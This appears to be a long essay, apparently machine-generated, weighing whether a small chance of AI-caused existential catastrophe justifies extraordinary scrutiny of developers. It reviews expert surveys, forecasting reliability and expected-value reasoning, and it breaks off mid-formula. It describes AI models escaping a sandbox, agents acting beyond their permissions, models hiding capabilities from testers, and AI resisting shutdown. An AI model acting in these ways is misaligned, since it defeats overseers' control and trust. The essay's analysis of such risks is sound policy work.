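# Does a small chance of existential catastrophe from AI justify extraordinary scrutiny of its developers?

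## The question and the argument behind it

Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems, and the heads of those three have publicly warned of the risk while continuing to build. Legislators, regulators, courts, company boards and voters therefore have to decide how closely to examine these companies when the chance of disaster may be small and nobody can measure it well.

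In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the question with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close family members when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström takes it as obvious that a sane passenger would say no.

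He compares this with the decision Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced in August 2025 over whether to release GPT-5. In both cases someone hopes for a harmless result, and the worst outcome is far larger than the hoped-for gain. Häggström notes three differences. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while no reliable estimate exists for a new AI model. The model could do much more good than the drive, but it also puts eight billion lives at risk instead of the four in the car. And the driver asks the people he might kill for permission, whereas Altman asked few or none. Häggström argues that all three differences increase the duty of restraint.

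He is most convincing about the missing permission. An unknown probability could as easily be far below 1% as above it, and a larger benefit is normally a reason to accept more risk. OpenAI has released GPT-5 and stronger models since without a catastrophe, but that proves little either way, because a jump with a 1% chance of a crash ends safely 99% of the time.

### Terms, and the decisions at issue

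An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a world where AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world where AI systems hold political control but people still largely run their own lives. A disaster that killed millions would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity could recover from it.

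A *developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems and decides whether to release them. *Scrutiny* means examining a developer's decisions, and a *restriction* is a rule that forbids, delays or limits training or release.

Ordinary software already receives some scrutiny. The maker tests its code, often with automated tools, before selling it. Outsiders then look for flaws, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty, and the maker releases patches. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor credit these practices, rather than limits on access to computers, with the defence against internet worms that had caused billions of dollars in damage. Much of this work happens after release, so it requires that people survive a failure and can fix its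 cause.

*Extraordinary scrutiny* consists of duties to disclose, to justify and to submit to outside examination before acting, beyond those that makers of ordinary products bear. Some such duties exist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European Union code of practice. But the US federal government has preferred a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies screen new models before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Outside evaluators still have only as much access as each company allows.

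The decisions in question begin well before a product launch:

- **Starting a large training run.** In August 2026 OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported.
- **Using a model inside the company.** OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, then paused the access when new kinds of failure appeared. Its tests had missed them, the company wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Häggström points out that testing is itself a form of internal use. A model with a talent for manipulating people would meet its testers before anyone had checked for that talent.
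- **Releasing a model.** OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. It released a successor in November, as described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).
- **Changing the company's own safety rules.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an internal policy that sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and ties the company's conduct to them. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it will continue to "use and evolve" that policy. A company that sets its own thresholds can tighten them, and it can also loosen them.

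AI companies already face these choices. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios in November 2026 that their companies were debating whether to keep some future models in-house or to stop training stronger ones. Neither company had announced such a step for its whole next generation of models, and Anthropic said that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk.

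### Why some people fear a catastrophe and others doubt it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the best-known warning, a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declaring that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The organisation noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement gives no probability, does not explain how extinction would happen and proposes no policy. It is good evidence that the company leaders who signed thought the danger deserved a public warning, but weak evidence of how large the danger is.

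Anthropic repeated the warning in its October 2026 IPO filing, which listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies that go public routinely list every hazard they can think of, so the phrase alone should not carry much weight, although few of them list existential risks.

The fear has two main sources, loss of control and misuse. On loss of control, Häggström argues that engineers can, perhaps soon, build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world, since nothing suggests that evolution brought humans near the limit of intelligence. Unless its makers give it goals that fit human welfare, the machine may pursue others at human expense. Almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. Cappelen and colleagues add that superhuman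 intelligence may not be necessary, because millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of the economy and of weapons could be dangerous enough. For catastrophe through misuse, a terrorist group would need only access to a sufficiently powerful system. Some informed people think the danger is close. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

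Doubters dispute almost every step. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute called *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to be a powerful tool like electricity or the internet, which stays under human control and changes society over decades because firms need time to build products and reorganise work around them. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They present their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so a reader could accept it in full and still think that a small chance of catastrophe remains. Other critics doubt that larger language models will ever learn to plan. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what everyone reads. Measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development also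 conflict. In November 2026 METR, a research non-profit, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI models themselves. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

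### The argument in five premises

The case for extraordinary scrutiny runs as follows.

1. The probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is credible.
2. The loss would be vast and irreversible.
3. The risk falls on people who did not agree to it.
4. The developer's own judgement is not a sufficient safeguard.
5. Scrutiny costs little compared with what it protects.

If all five premises are true, AI developers should have to disclose more, justify more and allow more outside examination than the makers of ordinary products. Any one of the premises could be false even if the other four are true.

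A probability is *credible* when someone can state a mechanism for the harm and support it with evidence that informed people take seriously, even if they dispute the number. Amodei has put the probability of catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 percent. Cappelen and colleagues test this premise by describing four routes to survival, any one of which would be enough. Science may stall before AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, or humanity may ban the research. If powerful systems are built, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. To dismiss the risk, a sceptic needs great confidence in at least one route, or fair confidence in several that would not all fail for the same reason. Cappelen and colleagues think this places the burden of proof on sceptics, but a sceptic may fairly reply that those who claim there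 is a danger should explain it first.

An existential catastrophe from AI would be irreversible, unlike ordinary software failures, which companies can repair and learn from. If the realistic disasters are terrible but recoverable, methods that work for chemical plants or aircraft may be good enough. The size of the loss also has to be weighed against the losses that advanced AI might prevent, including those from other threats to human survival.

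Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company told investors at length what could go wrong for them and told the public little. The two groups also differ in their ability to consent, since investors who dislike the risks can decline to buy shares, but nobody can opt out of extinction. Still, no society asks every resident before it permits an airport or a power station, and an informed decision by an elected legislature might stand in for individual permission. The remaining premises would still have force in that case, because people who accept a risk still want someone to check the safeguards.

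Anthropic's own filing is evidence that a developer's judgement has limits. In it, the company acknowledged that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Honest people can also misread their own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor, though sceptical of catastrophe, recount how the health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. However, developers know their systems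 better than any outsider, their staff would also die in an extinction, and OpenAI has held back a model without a court order. The premise fails if such knowledge and self-interest are enough to make developers' judgement reliable.

The claim that scrutiny is only a small burden is open to two objections. The burden may be larger than it looks, since scrutiny takes up skilled staff, puts trade secrets at risk and may favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork better than small ones. And however light the burden, scrutiny is of little use if examiners cannot tell a dangerous system from a safe one. Häggström doubts that current tests can reveal much about a model able to recognise a test and hide what it can do.

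### Scrutiny and restriction

Häggström goes well beyond scrutiny. He concludes that the companies' present course is morally impermissible, and he wants governments to impose "fierce regulation". Someone could accept all five premises and still reject these conclusions, because the fifth concerns only the burden of scrutiny. A ban has other drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of the banned work, and the ban would have to be enforced across rival countries, each of which would gain by carrying on. Anyone who wants a ban also has to show that it is worth these drawbacks.

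The separation also lets opponents of restriction support scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against what they call extraordinary intervention, chiefly precautionary limits that burden toolmakers and bypass normal lawmaking. But they list transparency and auditing requirements among the points on which both camps agree.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors are an example of scrutiny that does not restrict the developer. One of the four, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and will then publish two reports. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details but not to drop a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi also complains that the access falls short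 of what Altman had pledged.

Examining a risk may not change the decision to take it. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question, and their 1946 report described ignition as very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", as Häggström recounts. By then, the project had already gone ahead with the test, in July 1945.

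In practice, scrutiny can also act as a restriction. A developer that must submit evidence before a release has to wait while an examiner reads it. A fixed deadline for the examiner keeps that delay short, but it also limits how much the examiner can find.

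## Judging whether the probability is credible

The argument for extraordinary scrutiny begins with the premise that AI has a credible probability of causing an existential catastrophe. Nobody can measure that probability, so every figure in the debate is a judgement. The figures range from almost zero to the 99.99% that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). People in the field call such a figure a *p(doom)*. Some of them use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so two people who quote the same number may be worried about different events.

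### Surveys and forecasting panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records at predicting political events, about the chance of extinction. The participants worked for months and could earn money by persuading one another. The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and the middle half ranged from practically zero to 1%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that few participants changed their minds, and that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences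 in worldview that go well beyond AI. The figures are dated, since the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much wider pool of researchers since 2016. It asks about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the definition of existential catastrophe. In 2023 the median answer was 5%, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The newest edition, published in September 2026, reports answers from December 2024. According to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and analysed 1,580 replies. The median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%.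 About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

Only one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the question in the 2023 edition inflates the danger. AI Impacts defends the method in its *FAQ*, noting that four different wordings produced similar answers that year. The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less of their research. This makes the survey a weaker guide to what insiders think, but it also makes the answers harder to dismiss as company publicity.

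Researchers can give extinction a median probability of 10% and still worry more about other risks. In the same survey, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The December 2024 respondents were also divided on policy. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a later survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but the questions in the two surveys differed, so this may not be a change of mind.

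Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Experts also gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In September the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models. The medians below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and its later *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

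| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These figures put a rough ceiling on the probability of sudden extinction, because extinction would also count as an event that kills at least one person in ten. They do not measure the probability of existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from the death of one person in ten, and a permanent loss of control might kill nobody. The AI models' forecasts add little independent evidence, because the models learned from the same human arguments as everyone else.

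Loose definitions can make a forecast sound far worse than it is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarized the findings as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm that could kill millions. But the study also counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which a large enough cyberattack could cause without killing anyone.

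The public's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median answer was 35%, compared with 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The destruction of humanity can hardly be more likely than the death of 50 people, even allowing for the deadline in the second question. People who call extinction "somewhat likely" are probably expressing worry more than estimating its probability.

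### What company insiders said in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still heads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, publicly agreed. He put the risk that AI kills all humans over the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Doomsday tech*, an article by the news agency AFP reprinted in Prothom Alo.

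Others followed within days. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A month earlier he had told CNN the chance was 10 to 20%, adding that anyone who gives such numbers is making a wild guess. Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" in the same week as Hinton's BBC remark but gave no number. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that Altman told his staff he was open to slowing down and that Amodei published a call for slower development and outside evaluators.

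Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is older, and reports of it differ. Scribner describes it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. These claims are very different, so anyone relying on the figure would need to ask Amodei which he meant.

Hubinger's figure is at least five times what the institute's median expert gave for 2050, even though he was describing a much worse event and a shorter period. He may know something from unreleased systems that outsiders do not. Or safety work may attract people who already fear AI and surround them with colleagues who share that fear. A legislator cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing what Hubinger has seen. If the gap comes from private evidence, a duty to disclose would reveal it.

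### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no estimate of this kind is reliable enough to guide policy, though they do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. They republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and say in a new preface that the recent estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a number alone is not a reason. If somebody announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, a sensible listener would ask for the evidence. They then consider three ways a forecaster could supply it.

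One way to judge a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a *reference class*. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car insurance, different choices might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to estimate this way. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had done so, though a forecaster could still look at broken negotiations or forced changes of currency. Extinction through AI has no precedents even this close. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows how likely someone is to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

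A forecaster could also use a theory to calculate the risk. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are future inventions and how governments and companies will behave. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates rest on less well-supported assumptions than the physics of asteroids, and they don't address whether people could control such a system.

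The only remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their percentages and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, with no model or special evidence to support it. One forecaster imagined that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. Another thought that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

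Personal judgement can still deserve trust if the person has often been right before. To show why a good record would not help here, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. F and G each forecast a separate set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95% chance of scoring better than G?

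Nobody could detect G's habit of overestimating rare events from G's record. Under the *logarithmic score*, a standard measure, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what then happened. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. F's average advantage is on the order of 0.01 on those events, and so one ten-thousandth over all events. Luck moves the scores far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1 for each forecast, and its effect on an average falls only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Telling F and G apart would therefore take on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts. With the *Brier score*, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

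These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough, with all other assumptions unchanged. Only about a thousand of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. That is still a very large test, but "undetectable" is too strong. The more serious problem is that success on such a test might not carry over to forecasts of AI extinction. A good record on elections doesn't justify believing someone's prediction of an alien landing, and AI extinction may be just as different from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves.

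### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor think people have reasons to overestimate the risk, which matters if nobody can catch the error. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easy to imagine AI changing the world for the worse. They write that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. The problem also affects superforecasters, whose community overlaps with one that worries about existential risks.

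Scoring rules may also lead forecasters to give higher probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens suffers an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million loses almost nothing. A forecaster torn between zero and 1% therefore does better to say 1%.

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to go public soon when Coxon resigned, and that sceptics thought frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, also remarks on the timing. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that AI executives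 now escape regulation by talking about harm that may happen later, much as tobacco companies did by asking for more research into harm that was already happening. He notes that Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and did not observe it himself. European politicians were drafting rules on discrimination and deepfakes at the time.

The suspicion that these warnings are marketing is reasonable, and it should make a regulator discount what executives say about their own products, but it does not explain the whole fear. Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors, which suggests that frightening customers is not an obvious way to sell a product. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and attacked the company he was leaving. AI Impacts has recorded the worry since 2016, mostly among people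 who work outside these companies. A warning can also be true even if it is good for business. Kayser-Bril argues more strongly that talk of extinction can draw attention away from present harm, and legislators can respond by dealing with both.

### What the objections leave standing

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that every estimate so far is unreliable, it does not follow that the risk is low. A reader commenting on their essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters may also have reasons to guess too low, but they set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That rule is fair for a ban, but it is much less convincing as an objection to requiring developers to show their evidence.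 Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

Governments also often act on disputed expert judgement. Central banks set interest rates using forecasts that other economists reject, and ministers prepare for wars that don't closely resemble any earlier one. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that economists at least have past recessions to study. But a state that waited for a reference class before examining a new danger would be unprepared for it.

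The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do about it. An astronomer can work out the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody acts, and a government can then decide whether to deflect it. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might be assuming strict regulation or none. To judge a proposed rule, a legislator needs estimates of the risk with and without it, and the well-known personal estimates provide neither.

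Recent forecasting records are more useful for judging a related question, how well people predict AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions about AI with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully checked it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions made in spring 2026 about the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end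 of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median predictions of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours that April.

A person can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about the risk of extinction, but the experts on the institute's panel connected the two. They thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, so if they underrate the chance of rapid progress, their overall figure of 2% is also too low by their own reasoning. Todd's results also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who insists on using these numbers should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, because the superforecasters have lately done worse on AI. Sceptics can point out that humanity has survived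 much faster AI progress than expected, though this is weak evidence if the danger begins at a level that no system has reached.

### When an argument for safety may be wrong

Sceptics sometimes claim that the probability is not merely unknown but extremely small. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to test such a claim in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which they wrote after a public debate about whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. They observed that a calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind the calculation. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

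P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The safety argument produces this figure, and newspapers usually report it. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the argument contains a mistake, such as a wrong theory, a bad assumption or an arithmetic error.

Suppose that an expert panel puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and that arguments of this kind have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then 0.999 × 0.000000001, or almost exactly one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the panel's estimate, and nearly all of it comes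 from the chance that the panel made a mistake.

The total depends heavily on the third number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance were only one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion, and the panel would have been nearly right. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. Anyone defending the one-in-a-billion figure therefore has to show either that a mistake is far less likely than 1 in 1,000, or that the world would be safe even if the argument failed. A second, independent argument for safety would help with both.

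For AI, no one has produced an argument that could support a probability of catastrophe as low as one in a billion. The case for safety rests on predictions that progress will slow, that institutions will adapt or that engineers will keep control, and informed people would give each of these far more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The formula therefore rules out near-certainty that AI is safe, and it also rules out near-certainty of doom. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a book that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. If a reader gives their argument a one-in-twenty chance of being sound, it adds about 5% to that reader's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor are correct that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who uses the formula has to supply some of the numbers, such as the one in twenty,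 by judgement.

### A test of credibility

Legislators and judges cannot determine the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, but they can decide whether a claimed danger deserves attention. Four questions help them do this, and each would rule out a danger such as an alien landing.

One test of credibility is whether anyone has stated how the harm would happen. For AI, people have, though with gaps. Prothom Alo reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes an AI that makes and spreads new diseases, or that hacks early-warning systems and persuades people to start a nuclear war. Benthall replies that the immediate danger in these stories is a virus or a bomb, and that AI researchers have no special knowledge of either. He asks for a statement of the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, and why they are vulnerable. Few warnings include all three, and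 the least explained step is usually the one from many deaths to the death of everyone. Russell answers that chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. That may be true, but no one could check a claim that rests on it alone.

Some smaller versions of the harm have already occurred, including the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. These incidents show that systems can act outside their permissions, but not that a system could resist a determined effort to shut it down. As Scribner notes, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of human control. Some members of the forecasting panel expect smaller disasters to lower the eventual risk, because governments would react to them in time.

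Many experts with no stake in the answer take the danger seriously. The AI Impacts respondents mostly work outside the leading companies, and the superforecasters of 2022 had no AI products to sell. But agreement among people who have all read the same few books is weaker evidence than it seems, so a regulator should also ask virologists, military planners and people who run power grids.

The precise percentages have not survived criticism, because no one has provided the method that critics asked for, and a figure such as 99.99% deserves no weight. The more modest claim, that the chance is too large to ignore, has survived, because critics have shown that the evidence is poor but not that the danger is absent.

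A claim that passes all four tests, even partly, deserves a range. A defensible range for existential catastrophe from AI is about 0.4%, the superforecasters' median in 2022, to about 10%, the median in the latest survey of researchers. These figures are answers to different questions, and the true probability may lie outside the range. Hubinger's estimate is above it, and the upper end could rise if he or his employer showed the evidence for that estimate. Someone deciding on a rule can work through the decision at both ends of the range. If the rule makes sense at 0.4%, the dispute does not need to be settled first, but if it makes sense only near 10%, its supporters are relying on a figure they cannot yet justify to a sceptic.

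## Weighing a small probability against an enormous loss

Suppose that releasing a new AI model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The standard way to weigh such a chance is to calculate its *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. One millionth of 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". A 0.4% chance of extinction would mean 32 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance would mean 800 million.

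The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average, since the release would kill either everyone or no one. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of drivers, so its payouts come close to the expected total in most years. Humanity cannot rely on them in the same way, because nobody would be left after an extinction to make up the loss.

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes a defence of expected value that does not depend on repetition. It starts from rules for consistent preferences, such as *transitivity*, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Breaking the rules can lead a person to accept a series of trades that leaves them certainly worse off. Anyone who follows them all behaves as if maximising expected *utility*, a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. But Kosonen notes that the same rules imply a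 limit on utility, so they cannot justify multiplying a small probability by ever larger numbers.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

The potential loss is much larger if future generations count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the smaller war. Parfit considered the difference between the two wars far greater, because survivors of the smaller one could rebuild a civilisation that might last for a very long time.

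Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, estimated that loss at 10^16 future human lives, roughly the number Earth would support if a billion people lived on it at a time for a billion years. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Bostrom counts future lives equally because he compares distance in time to distance in space. In an interview reproduced in Little Green Footballs' *We’re Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction*, he argues that a person born later matters as much as a person alive now, just as a person on the moon matters as much as a person next door. People who give great weight to the very distant future call themselves *longtermists*.

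Some critics answer that a person who never exists is not a victim, so extinction wrongs only the 8 billion people it kills. Others think that people have stronger duties to those close to them in time, much as parents have stronger duties to their own children, though most philosophers who write about the question disagree. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that the odds of an action doing predictable good in a billion years are negligible, because the uncertainties compound. That is a good objection to most plans for the distant future, but it is weaker here because extinction is among the few events whose effect on human beings a billion years from now is easy to predict.

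David Thorstad objects to the arithmetic in Bostrom's calculation, the first example in his series of posts *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which is about how people have inflated the value of reducing the risk. Humanity would have to survive for ten million centuries to produce all 10^16 lives, and surviving this century does not guarantee surviving the later ones. Even if the risk in each later century were only one in a million, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long.

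Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, reaches a more surprising result by extending a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the simplest version, every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same probability of existential catastrophe, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

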